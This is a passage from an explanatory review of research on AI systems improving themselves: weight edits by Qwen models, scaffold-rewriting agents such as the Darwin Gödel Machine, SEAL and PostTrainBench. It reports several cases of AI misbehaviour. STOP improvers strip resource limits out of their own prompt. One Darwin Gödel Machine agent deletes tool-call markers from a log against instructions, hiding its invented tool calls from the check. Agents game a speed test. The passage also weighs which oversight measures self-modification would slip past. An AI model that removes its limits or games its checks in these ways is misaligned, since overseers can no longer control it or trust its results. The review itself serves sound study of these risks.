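Mathematicians call such a change rank-one because every row of the matrix it subtracts is a multiple of the same row. In a real model, $u$ seldom lines up with one coordinate, so the edit shifts nearly all the weights in the matrix by small amounts. The editor still only has to choose a direction, a place and a strength.

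The 27B model found the direction by averaging its hidden states over 20 answers that had finished and over 20 that had run out of tokens, then taking the difference. It first tried the edit in layers 56 and 48 out of 64, where the two kinds of answer differed a lot, but most of its tests there gave worse results. It then suggested that the problem might start earlier, and removed 5% of the direction from two matrices at layer 8. All three paired tests favoured this edit, and none of these steps required knowing what any particular weight did.

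In a later session, the same model raised accuracy by 4.0 points using a large strength, $\alpha = 5$, on two matrices of layer 63. Since $1 - 5 = -4$, this edit reversed the output along the chosen direction and made it four times as large.

### Gains from finishing in time

This larger gain came from eight further sessions with the 27B model, for which Fan and colleagues changed the rules. The model could now test up to four edits side by side in one forward pass. Fan and colleagues also instructed it to test the parts of an edit separately. Before the model could submit an edit, the software tried it on 256 reserved practice problems that the model couldn't see, and reported the result.

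The model withdrew in five of the eight sessions. Its three submitted edits raised accuracy on the 490 held-out problems from 57.2% to 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%. The smallest gain could easily be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 1.9. The largest is unlikely to be, with an interval of 5.0 to 8.1 points. Two sessions under an earlier version of these rules produced no submissions.

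The best edit was also the simplest. It added 0.5 to a setting called the time-step bias in all 48 of the 27B model's linear attention layers. According to the model's explanation, this makes the information stored in those layers fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often.

Nearly all of the improvement seems to come from the edited models finishing more of their answers. The unedited model ran out of tokens on 33.6% of its answers to the held-out problems, compared with 26.1% for the model with the best edit and 28.8% for the model with the second-best. An unfinished answer counts as wrong, so dividing the accuracy by the share of answers that finished gives the success rate among finished answers, which is about 86% for all three models.

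That is a real gain for anyone who pays for tokens, but a modest kind of self-improvement. Only 5.6% of the original model's answers were looping when they reached the limit. Most of the others that reached it were just too long, and a higher limit might have fixed many of them without any edit. Takehi's team saw much the same with Qwen3.5-0.8B. In both cases the editor found a single fault that made the model fail some questions it could otherwise have answered correctly, and it's unclear how many such faults a well-trained model has.

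Fan and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy of "the model in use" only rises over the eight sessions. This is partly luck, because the three submissions happened to arrive in ascending order of accuracy. Each session started from the original weights, and the software compared each new edit with the original model, not with the edited model it would replace. If the best edit had come first, the next submission would have replaced it with a worse one.

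Both papers are also very new preprints that no journal or conference has reviewed. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from an automated newsroom, reports finding no independent replication of the Fan experiments as of 26 November.

### Repairing a damaged copy

When a model fails to improve itself, it may lack the skill, or its weights may contain nothing that a small edit could fix. To distinguish these explanations, Fan and colleagues took a copy of each model and overwrote eight rows of one matrix with random numbers, spread 200 times as widely as the matrix's own weights. The damaged copies solved none of the held-out problems. Each undamaged model was then asked to repair its damaged copy, told only that some values were corrupt. This test gives the fairest comparison between the four model sizes because all of them had the same token and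 time limits.

The 2B model made no edit. The 4B model misread an error in its own statistics, placed the damage in layer 21 instead of layer 15, and submitted an edit that left the copy at 0%. The 9B model also submitted an edit that left its copy at 0%, although its code had revealed the damaged matrix. The code printed the spread of every matrix of the relevant kind, and the damaged one had a spread about eight times that of any other. The model did not mention this and continued adding noise.

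The 27B model compared the largest weight in each matrix with the median weight. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162.3 in the others. The model identified the right matrix but also concluded that the damage was widespread, so it capped extreme weights in 20 matrices at 15 times each matrix's median. This raised the copy's accuracy from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model.

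Fan and colleagues later tested the parts of this repair separately. Capping the named matrix alone brought the copy to 55.0%, while capping only the other 19 left it with one correct answer out of 200. So the model's diagnosis was half right, and acting on the wrong half lowered the copy's score by 22 points. The repair also helped on problems with images, which the model had not used in making it. On six image tests, the copy's score rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

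The damage had to be very conspicuous, because noise 20 or 60 times as wide as the original weights hardly affected the model's accuracy. The repair didn't recover the lost values. The capped numbers are unrelated to the originals and work because they are small enough to do little harm. The 9B model had the access it needed and, briefly, the evidence. Its failure is more striking because finding a value a thousand times too large takes only elementary statistics.

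### The edited model as the next editor

In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) built SELFWRITE, a system in which an edited model goes on to edit itself, unlike in Fan's experiments. They started with Qwen3.8-27B. In each generation, the current model answered 500 new practice problems and examined its answers and weights. Then, in eight independent sessions, it wrote programs that built candidate edits. The software tested every candidate on a fixed set of 500 gate problems that the model could not read. If the best candidate beat the current model, the software merged it into the weights, and the merged model became the editor for the next generation. The norm of each edit (an overall measure of its size) could be at most a tenth of the norm of the matrix it changed.

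Over five generations, accuracy on the gate problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45%, with successive gains of 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0 percentage points. The last generation kept the model it started with because the rules required a strict improvement. On 500 test problems not used to choose the edits, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%.

The gate figures should be discounted somewhat. Even if the edits did nothing useful, small changes to the weights would alter some answers, and the best of eight candidates would usually come out slightly ahead. The 0.10-point step is two more correct answers out of 2,000. The test problems avoid this bias, and the overall gain on them is smaller than at the gate, at 29 more correct answers out of 2,000, or 1.45 points. Zhang and Li give no interval for it. Fan's intervals, from 490 problems with eight answers each, extend about 1.5 points on either side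 of the estimate. SELFWRITE used a different model and different problems, with four answers to each, but if its uncertainty is similar, its gain is hard to distinguish from no gain.

The results also don't show that editing made the model a better editor, which recursive self-improvement would require. The unedited model made the largest step, and the later steps follow no upward trend. Later editors could also read the best earlier programs and the gate results of every earlier attempt, an advantage unrelated to their weights. Zhang and Li could have separated the effect of the edited weights from the effect of this information by having the original model write the later edits with the same information, but they report no such comparison. They also don't compare the edits with random ones that went through the same selection.

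### Help from the tools and the prompt

Fan and colleagues gave the models four small helper functions. One listed the matrices through which a layer writes its output, one scaled a vector to length one, one computed the scaled difference between the averages of two groups, and one calculated $W - \alpha uu^{\top}W$. The 27B model's edit at layer 8 consists of almost exactly these operations. The model itself chose the layer, the answers to compare and the strength of the edit, and decided whether the results were good enough.

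The instructions also told each model to look first at its wrong and unfinished answers, to check at several strengths that a change really affected the behaviour, and to keep an edit only if it helped on problems the model hadn't used to choose it. In effect, a person with experience of this kind of research had written down how to do it. Zhang and Li's prompt went further and suggested the edit itself, which was to contrast the hidden activity on right and wrong answers and remove the difference from a layer's output matrices.

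The help probably mattered a lot for SELFWRITE. Goworek and colleagues tested the same Qwen3.8-27B model without tools and found it poor at working with raw weights. Its Breakout networks averaged below 5 points, and in a little under 40% of attempts it correctly named the game that a network played. Although the model could barely read a small network, it could still edit a large one when given software to measure hidden states and a prompt specifying which measurement to make.

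A developer who wants to keep a model from knowing how to edit weights has to check its helper functions and stored examples as well as its training. An engineer might add these to a research system for an unrelated purpose, such as studying why it makes mistakes.

The help alone wasn't enough, though. The 2B, 4B and 9B models had the same helpers and advice, and the 9B model didn't follow the advice about testing on fresh problems. The 27B model's best edit, the change to the time-step biases, didn't use the projection formula. That model had some relevant understanding of its own and was much better at using the information it was given.

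### Is access enough, and is it necessary?

At face value, these experiments suggest that a model needs access to its weights to improve them, but that access alone leads to little improvement. Both claims need some qualification.

The smaller models failed even though they were allowed to change almost any weight, which supports the view that access isn't sufficient, at least with 20 forward passes. With 20,000 passes, a model that understood nothing might still find a small improvement by trial and error. SELFWRITE's gate already works partly this way, since it picks the best of eight candidates whether or not the editor understood why that candidate helped. More computing power and a reliable test could therefore replace some of the missing knowledge, but neither paper measures how much.

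The smaller models also lacked more than knowledge of machine learning. The 2B model couldn't write reliable code, and the 9B model designed tests that couldn't detect harm. Fan and colleagues conclude that scale added "the experiment around the edit rather than the edit itself". If so, withholding knowledge may be an awkward way to prevent self-editing in a scientific assistant, because designing fair tests and responding to the results is much of what a scientist would want it to do.

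The experiments don't test whether access is necessary, because no session took away write permission. Some program has to write to the weights file, but the model that finds the edit doesn't need write permission itself. Astra edited another model's weights, and it wrote Breakout networks as plain text for people to load. The 27B model's best edit fits in one sentence, and a researcher could apply it from that sentence in a few minutes.

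The ability to run tests was harder to do without. Most of the 27B model's ideas were wrong, which it learned by testing them. It withdrew its edit when it had 7 slow passes and found one worth submitting when it had 20 quick ones, although the answer limit was also shorter in the second case. A model that could read its weights but never run an edited version would presumably have proposed the harmful changes to layers 48 and 56 with some confidence. So if a model can still test modified copies of itself, a developer who blocks only writing to the weights file leaves the more useful permission in place.

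Blocking training wouldn't have been enough either, because neither experiment computed a gradient. Each of the sessions behind Fan's largest gains took a few hours on a single graphics processor. Rules aimed at training jobs or large clusters would miss edits like these, but comparing the weights file with a saved copy would reveal them.

Fan's first sessions also gave the models more access than the researchers intended. The Python process ran under the same user account as the software that controlled the experiment, and nothing prevented it from reading other files. Fan and colleagues later reviewed all 573 code runs and found that no model had opened a weights file, a record of the damage or a held-out problem, but the 2B model had loaded part of the controlling software and created an empty folder next to it. For the eight later sessions, they restricted the process to its own working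 folder.

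## Agents that rewrite their own code while their weights stay fixed

A developer can prevent weight edits like those in Fan's experiments by denying a model access to its weights, and still let it rewrite its scaffold, the software around it. Several research groups have built agents that rewrite their scaffolds, and some of these agents got much better at their tasks while their weights stayed fixed. Fixed weights therefore don't prevent self-improvement, though they may limit how far it goes.

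### An early self-improving program

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built a simple version. Their "improver" is a short program that takes some other program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for better versions, and returns whichever scores highest. Since the improver is a program too, it can work on its own code. Let $I_t$ be the improver after $t$ rounds, $L$ the language model, and $\hat{u}$ a score for improvers, namely the average quality of the programs they produce on a set of tasks. Each round is then

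$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L)$$

The model $L$ has no subscript because it stays the same throughout.

Zelikman's team tested the improvers on a puzzle where a program must work out which bits in a string determine its label, even though some labels are wrong. Average results rose over the first few rounds with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. All three models had the same permission to rewrite the same code, so the difference presumably came from their skill. An improver that GPT-4 produced in four rounds also beat the original on five new tasks, raising the score on one of them, finding solutions to logical formulas, from 21.2% to 75.1%.

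Zelikman and colleagues first wrote limits on the improver's resource use into its own prompt, but later versions of the improver removed them. The researchers then moved the limits into the description of the scoring function, which was separate from the code the improver was rewriting.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same idea to a complete coding agent. A Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests. The system also keeps many variants of the agent, an idea borrowed from evolution.

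The run starts from a single agent, which consists of a frozen model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main version), a tool for running shell commands, and a tool that can view a file or overwrite it completely. This agent is the first entry in an archive. In each round, the controlling software picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few children so far. An agent that solves a share $\alpha$ of its test problems and has $n$ working children gets the weight

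$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n}$$

and its chance of selection is proportional to $w$. An agent that solves half its problems and has four working children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One that solves a fifth of its problems and has no children has a weight of about 0.047, so the software picks even this much weaker agent about half as often.

A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's code and the record of a problem the parent failed, including the hidden tests that the solution had to pass. It proposes one general improvement and writes it as a programming task. The parent carries out this task on its own code, producing a child agent.

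In the main version, the software then tests the child on 10 coding problems, and on 50 more if the child can still edit code. It tests the most promising agents on another 140. Any child that can still edit code goes into the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent, and the next round begins.

### Gains, and how much self-editing added

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On a subset of SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, the best agent solved 50.0%, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but that score was probably several points too high because the agent was picked for having the top score on a small test. The SWE-bench figure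 may be somewhat too high for the same reason.

Many of the improvements were ordinary software engineering. The agents gave themselves a tool that could replace specific text in a file, whereas the original tool had to overwrite the whole file. They also began making several attempts at a problem and having a model choose the best. These changes don't take much knowledge of machine learning, so leaving that subject out of a model's training data might not have prevented them.

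Zhang's team also put newer models into the finished agents. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the changes from the SWE-bench run raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%, but the changes from the Polyglot run raised the Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

They then switched off parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (search tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
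| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad edit damages the agent that has to make all the later ones.

In the third version, the starting agent makes every change, so no improved agent ever edits itself. This version still achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. A ban on agents editing their own code would therefore have prevented only about two fifths of the improvement if one fixed agent could still edit the others.

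The rest of the gain is the best evidence here that improvement can be recursive. In the full SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent did all the editing, so the improved agents seem to have been better at editing. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a ten-point gap is unlikely to be only luck.

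### What the agents could not change

Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated sandboxes with strict time limits and limited network access. The agents could edit their own Python code but not the software that chose parents and maintained the archive. Because the archive keeps every working version, a person can trace how each one came about. Zhang's team found no sign of harmful behaviour in the main experiments.

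Zhang and colleagues imposed two of the most important restrictions mainly to save computing power. They kept the weights frozen because training a large model takes a lot of it, and fixed the selection process because their budget was limited. Their plans for future work include letting agents change both. Even with these restrictions, a run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

Later projects have loosened some of the limits. *Hyperagents*, described in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem, without a separate search beforehand.

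A side experiment shows how an agent can interfere with its own evaluation through code it's allowed to edit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as plain text without running the tool, and Zhang's team asked the system to fix this. To detect the fault, their software inserted special markers in the log whenever a tool ran, then checked whether the model had copied the markers into its own text. One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications in its lineage by removing the markers from the log, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model could still invent tool calls, but the test could no longer detect them.

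The agent managed this although the checking functions were hidden from it. When agents could read those functions, such gaming was more frequent.

### An agent for AI research

The Darwin Gödel Machine rests on the assumption that an agent which gets better at coding also gets better at rewriting itself. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured research ability more directly. Its system, AIDE², has an inner agent that works on AI research tasks, such as training a model to reach a target score, and an outer agent that rewrites the inner agent's code. Every inner agent gets the same dollar budget for a given task, so it can't raise its score just by spending more. The outer loop judges each inner agent on a different set of scores from the one it sees while it works.

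In an eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the software accepted seven. The inner agent's average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that engineers at the company Weco AI had developed over two years. Two more complete runs produced two and four accepted rewrites. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks not used in the selection, including one on weather forecasting, which the selection tasks didn't cover. Part of the gain may come from shorter prompts. On two of the benchmarks, the final agent's prompts were about 50 times shorter than the original agent's, which left money for more attempts.

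No agent rewrote itself in the main run, although the title calls the work recursive self-improvement. The outer agent was always the one Weco's engineers had built, so the setup resembles the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the starting agent does all the editing. The outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the inner agents on a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash.

In a follow-up, Srikanth and colleagues put one of the discovered agents in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps. The final scores averaged 0.780, compared with 0.782 for three runs under the engineers' agent. They consider the comparison inconclusive, and more runs would have been very expensive.

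The rewrites made agents less likely to exploit a flawed test. Srikanth's team asked agents to speed up small programs for graphics processors, then checked whether the programs also ran faster in a real training job. The original agent gamed the speed test in 55% of 38 cases and the final agent in 32%, although nobody had selected agents for this. The difference is nine cases, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

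The final agent's code also contains a repair to a scoring script that had marked all of a task's test cases as failed whenever a single one failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the flaw when it could have exploited it. It's still somewhat uncomfortable that an agent could change how its work was scored by editing its own code.

### What fixed weights guarantee

Sebastian Bobadilla-Suarez and two colleagues at the software company OnCorps give a short mathematical argument in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that improvement with fixed weights must eventually slow down. Suppose that the quality of a system's work starts at $V_0$ and can never exceed a ceiling $B$, and that round $t$ of self-revision adds $\eta_t$. Then

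$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \le B - V_0$$

If quality starts at 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.9, future gains can total at most 0.3. A steady gain of 0.05 per round could last at most six rounds. Improvement can continue forever only if the gains shrink towards zero, for example by halving each round from 0.15 to 0.075 to 0.0375 and so on.

To apply this to an AI agent, Bobadilla-Suarez's team assume that the weights set a ceiling that no scaffold the model can build will exceed. They also assume that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of changes the agent can reach while the weights stay the same. In their example, an agent writes a script for running tests in isolation and keeps it for later rounds, which lets it check patches it couldn't check before.

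In the example above, suppose the agent's original tools let it reach only 0.7. Its gains shrink as it approaches that level, and an observer might conclude that it has nearly finished improving. Then it writes the test script, which lets it reach 0.8, and its gains pick up again. The ceiling is still 0.9, but it is a poor guide to how fast the agent will improve. Rules that require a new safety test only after retraining would miss this kind of growth.

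Neither assumption is proved, and nobody knows how to measure a real model's ceiling. The ceiling also depends on what counts as part of the system. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the ideas for improvements came from o1, a different model from the one inside the coding agent. A scaffold that can call a stronger model or start a training job may be able to get past the ceiling of the weights it began with. Frozen weights could guarantee a ceiling only if the developer denied the scaffold both kinds of access.

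The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its SWE-bench score by changing its scaffold while keeping the same weights. This doesn't establish that scaffold changes let an agent solve problems it couldn't solve before, because the score counts problems solved in one complete run of the agent. Given a hundred runs at each problem, the starting agent might have solved many of the same ones. In that case, the new scaffold only helped the agent find those solutions in fewer runs.

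Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose, but don't run, an experiment that would separate these possibilities. A researcher would keep the model fixed and start the agent with no tools, then add permission to run tests, a way to search code, and permission to write and keep new tools, one at a time. At each step, they would count the problems the agent solves in at least one of many attempts. If that number stays flat, the scaffold isn't extending the agent's reach, and checking only the weights misses nothing. If it rises, the assumption about growing reach is right for those tools.

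Even if the reachable set grows, the system doesn't necessarily get better. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) consider a system that repeatedly changes how it learns because each change improves its results on a limited sample. They prove that it can still learn reliably from data of any kind only if the whole family of predictors its changes can reach has bounded capacity. Capacity here is roughly how many examples the family can fit, whatever their labels are.

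In one example from Wang and colleagues, a learner separates points on a line with a polynomial and may raise the degree whenever that seems to help. A polynomial of degree 19 can match any labels on 20 distinct points, even random ones, so each increase in degree can look like progress while predictions for new points get worse. They recommend accepting a change only if it improves results on separate data by a set margin and keeps capacity under a cap that depends on the amount of data. The margin is easy to apply to a coding agent, but it's unclear how to calculate the capacity of an agent that can write arbitrary Python.

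### Evidence that revision levels off

Bobadilla-Suarez's team collected data only from agents that revised their work while their scaffold stayed the same. The team gave two Claude models, Sonnet and the weaker Haiku 4.5, four rounds to fix each of 55 problems from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. Each model attempted each problem five times with each of three kinds of feedback, for a total of 1,650 runs. The average gain in the share of tests passed fell with each successive revision, from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029 for Sonnet and from 0.097 to 0.036 to 0.033 for Haiku.

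We would expect that pattern below a fixed ceiling, but it could arise without one. The average includes problems the agent had already solved, which cannot raise it further. The unsolved problems also become fewer and harder with each round. The software stopped as soon as an agent passed a problem's tests, so nobody knows what further revision would have done.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also examined 401 sessions in which programmers at their company worked with AI. In 70% of the sessions with more than one saved change, the changes got smaller as the session went on. They found the same kind of decline, slightly slower, in 9,395 sessions from before AI coding tools. Programmers tend to make large changes first and then polish, with or without AI. The data therefore can't show that AI-assisted work levels off because the agents have run out of reachable changes. They also can't show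 whether a new scaffold would restart the gains, because the researchers never compared scaffolds.

### Editors of different skill under the same rules

Bobadilla-Suarez's team cite one experiment as fitting their argument. In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents*, Xue and Yang (2026) had one model improve the written instructions another model uses to solve problems. These instructions are part of the scaffold, and the weights of both models stayed fixed.

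Xue and Yang compared a fixed procedure with an open-ended one, using the same goal, data and permitted operations for both. In the fixed procedure, called SkillOpt, software determines when to run tests, has the editing model analyse successes and failures separately, allows only small edits, and keeps an edit only if the score rises. In the open-ended procedure, the editing model chooses what to test, how much to rewrite, which earlier version to return to, and when to stop.

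Throughout the table, the model following the instructions was the small Qwen3.5-4B. LiveMath has 124 mathematics problems for the final test, and SearchQA has 1,400 questions.

| Who wrote the instructions | LiveMath | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 30.6% | 66.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fixed procedure | 55.6% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, open-ended | no valid action | no valid action |
| Qwen3.5-27B, fixed procedure | 58.9% | 71.6% |
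| Qwen3.5-27B, open-ended | 49.2% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.5, fixed procedure | 61.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.5, open-ended | 65.3% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.5, one rewrite with no testing | 27.4% | 69.0% |

GPT-5.5, the strongest editor, did better when it could organise the work itself than under the fixed procedure. The medium-sized Qwen3.5-27B did worse that way, although it still improved on the original instructions. The smallest model produced no command that the software could execute.

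The comparison between the two procedures isn't quite fair to the medium model. Xue and Yang capped its open-ended run at the number of tokens GPT-5.5 had used, while the fixed procedure kept its own, usually larger budget. A less skilled editor might need more tests to reach the same result. Each score also comes from a single run, and the medium model's 9.7-point deficit on LiveMath amounts to 12 problems.

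The cap matters less for comparisons between editors, because the two larger models had the same permissions and a similar budget. Moving from the medium model to GPT-5.5 raised the open-ended result by 16.1 points on LiveMath and 7.1 on SearchQA. Under the fixed procedure, the same change added only 2.4 and 0.6 points. The editor's skill therefore mattered much more when it had to plan the work itself than when people had already planned it. A developer who relies on a model's limited skill to prevent self-improvement could undo much of that protection by giving the model a good procedure.

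The model following the instructions had the same weights in every row. It scored 65.3% on LiveMath with GPT-5.5's instructions but only 49.2% with the medium editor's, so its own limits can't explain the lower score. Bobadilla-Suarez's team read the result as a sign that changes to a scaffold help only as far as the frozen model allows, which may be true of the editing model.

The last row of the table compares different levels of access for an editor of the same skill. GPT-5.5 rewrote the instructions once, without seeing examples or running tests. This improved the SearchQA instructions slightly but made the LiveMath ones worse. Xue and Yang found the same when GPT-5.5 rewrote the instructions for another copy of itself. On LiveMath, the copy's score fell from 38.7% to 34.7% after the untested rewrite and rose to 68.5% when GPT-5.5 could test its changes.

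## Models that write training data and run training

Researchers have also begun to hand parts of the training process to language models. A model may write the examples that a fixed program then trains it on, or an agent may build the whole training pipeline. In both cases gradient descent finds the new weights, so the model doesn't have to work out an edit itself, unlike Fan's models, which did.

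### One cycle of SEAL

Training a model once on a new document teaches it little of the document's content. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) compare learning from a document to studying for an exam, where many students rewrite the material as notes before learning it. Their system, SEAL, built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a model write its own notes, called a "self-edit", and then trains the model on them. A self-edit can also specify training settings, such as the step size.

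In the experiment on learning facts, the researchers' software gives a short passage to Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, and asks it to list the passage's implications. If the passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work, the model might write that construction began in about 1924. The model writes five different lists for each passage. The software fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each list, then tests the copy with questions about the passage without showing it the passage. After doing this for 50 passages, the software keeps the best list for each and fine-tunes the original model to write more lists like those. This last step is a simple form of reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce rewarded outputs more often.

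If $\theta_t$ stands for the weights at the start of a round, $\text{SE}$ for a self-edit and $r$ for its reward (1 for a list the software keeps, 0 for the others), the two kinds of training are

$$\theta'_t = \text{FineTune}(\theta_t, \text{SE}), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \text{Reinforce}(\theta_t, \text{SE}, r)$$

Both start from $\theta_t$. The adapted weights $\theta'_t$ hold the facts from the passage, but the software uses them only to compute the reward and then discards them. After a round, the model is better at writing notes but has not kept what the copies learned from those notes.

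### How much the notes helped

Zweiger and colleagues tested the method on 974 questions about 200 new passages. They trained either a fresh copy of the model on each passage or one copy on all 200.

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
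| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL, after two rounds of reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 43.8% |

When copies of the model learn one passage at a time, SEAL leads GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, by only about seven questions, so it's safer to say that the small model caught up. Reinforcement learning added 7.3 points in this setting but only 2.8 when one copy had to learn all the passages, and further rounds brought diminishing returns.

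The model needed hardly any knowledge of machine learning for this. Listing what follows from a paragraph takes reading comprehension, and the researchers' software tested which lists worked by training on them. Removing every machine learning paper from the model's training data would probably have made little difference to the result.

### Choosing the training settings

A second experiment did involve some machine learning knowledge. Zweiger and colleagues used ARC puzzles, in which a few pairs of grids illustrate a rule that the solver has to apply to a new grid. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with only a billion weights, chose how to train itself on each puzzle's examples. It could add altered copies of the grids, such as rotated or flipped ones, and it set the step size, the number of passes through the data and which part of the text counted towards the error.

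Without training on the examples, the model solved none of the eight test puzzles. When it trained on them using settings it chose itself, 8 of 40 attempts (20%) succeeded before reinforcement learning, and 29 of 40 (72.5%) succeeded after reinforcement learning on 11 other puzzles. With a configuration written by people, the model solved all eight.

These percentages are weak evidence of performance on ARC in general, because the researchers picked puzzles that the small model could solve after suitable training. The same human-designed configuration also worked for every puzzle, so SEAL may have found one good combination of settings without learning to fit the settings to each puzzle.

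The model tried 15 sets of settings on each of the 11 puzzles, or 165 trials in total, and the whole procedure took two to three hours on a single graphics processor. Fan's experiments left open how far trial and error can replace knowledge. Here, 165 trials and a reliable test gave a very small model most of the practical knowledge it had lacked, although it was choosing from a short list of options that people had prepared.

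### Forgetting

In a separate test, Zweiger and colleagues had the model write notes on a sequence of passages and carried the changed weights forward from each passage to the next. Its accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell as the edits accumulated, though it didn't collapse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting: training on new material can overwrite what a network learned before. SEAL has no mechanism to prevent it, so a model that kept learning this way would lose some of what it had learned from earlier passages. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalising self-edits that damage earlier results.

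SEAL's self-edits also cover only a small part of what a self-modifying system might do. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up study, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, including its scaffold. In both studies, the model supplies only data and settings, which a fixed procedure then applies.

### Agents that build the whole pipeline

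A base model, which has only been pretrained, can continue a text but is often poor at answering a question in the form the user wants. Companies turn it into an assistant through post-training, which consists of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do this work by themselves.

Each agent had 28 tasks, one for each combination of four small base models and seven tests. The tests included mathematics, programming, science questions and health advice. For each task, the agent received a base model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one H100 graphics processor, but no starter code, training data or settings. It had to improve the model it was given and could not train on test questions or alter the scoring software. A separate language model checked for violations, and any run it flagged received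 the original base model's score.

To combine the seven tests, Rank and colleagues compared the base models with the official instruction-tuned versions, which the models' own developers had post-trained. Test $i$ has the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{official}} - s_i^{\text{base}}}$$

before the weights are scaled to add up to one. Closing the whole gap on any one test therefore adds the same amount to the average, about 6.2 points.

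| System | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| Official instruction-tuned versions | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% |
| Base models with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% |
| Base models without examples | 7.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | 7.4% |

The conference version of *PostTrainBench*, from ICML 2026, puts the best agent somewhat higher, at 27.9%.

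The agents' results look less impressive beside the 18.1% that base models reached with a few worked examples in the prompt and no training. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test where guessing would score 25%, the base models got 8.5% without examples, largely because they gave answers in the wrong format. Opus 4.6 raised this to 25.5%. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% overall fairly easily just by teaching base models to follow instructions and format their answers. Getting close to the official versions probably requires harder methods.

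Agents beat the official versions on a few narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, where a model has to write correctly formatted requests to other software, while Google's own version scored 67%. But Google was building a general assistant, and the agent had only one test to prepare for. Function calling also accounts for about a third of Opus 4.6's total gain over the base models.

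Newer agents have come much closer. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026), which proposes its own method for automated post-training, compares several of them on the Qwen3-4B base model. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 30.8%, compared with 4.5% for the base model and 44.8% for the official version. GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap, while Opus 4.6 had closed 36% of the average gap in the larger study. The comparison is rough because the larger study used four base models. On creative writing, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.6%, compared with 37.2% for Opus 4.8 and 49.2% for the official version.

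### Does PostTrainBench measure knowledge?

The agents all had essentially the same permissions and the same processor, so these can't explain most of the large differences between their scores. Qwen3 Max and Opus 4.5 both ran in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, but Qwen3 Max scored 7.4% and Opus 4.5 scored 17.1%. Many of Qwen3 Max's runs ended early without producing a usable model, so access alone achieved very little, as in Fan's experiments.

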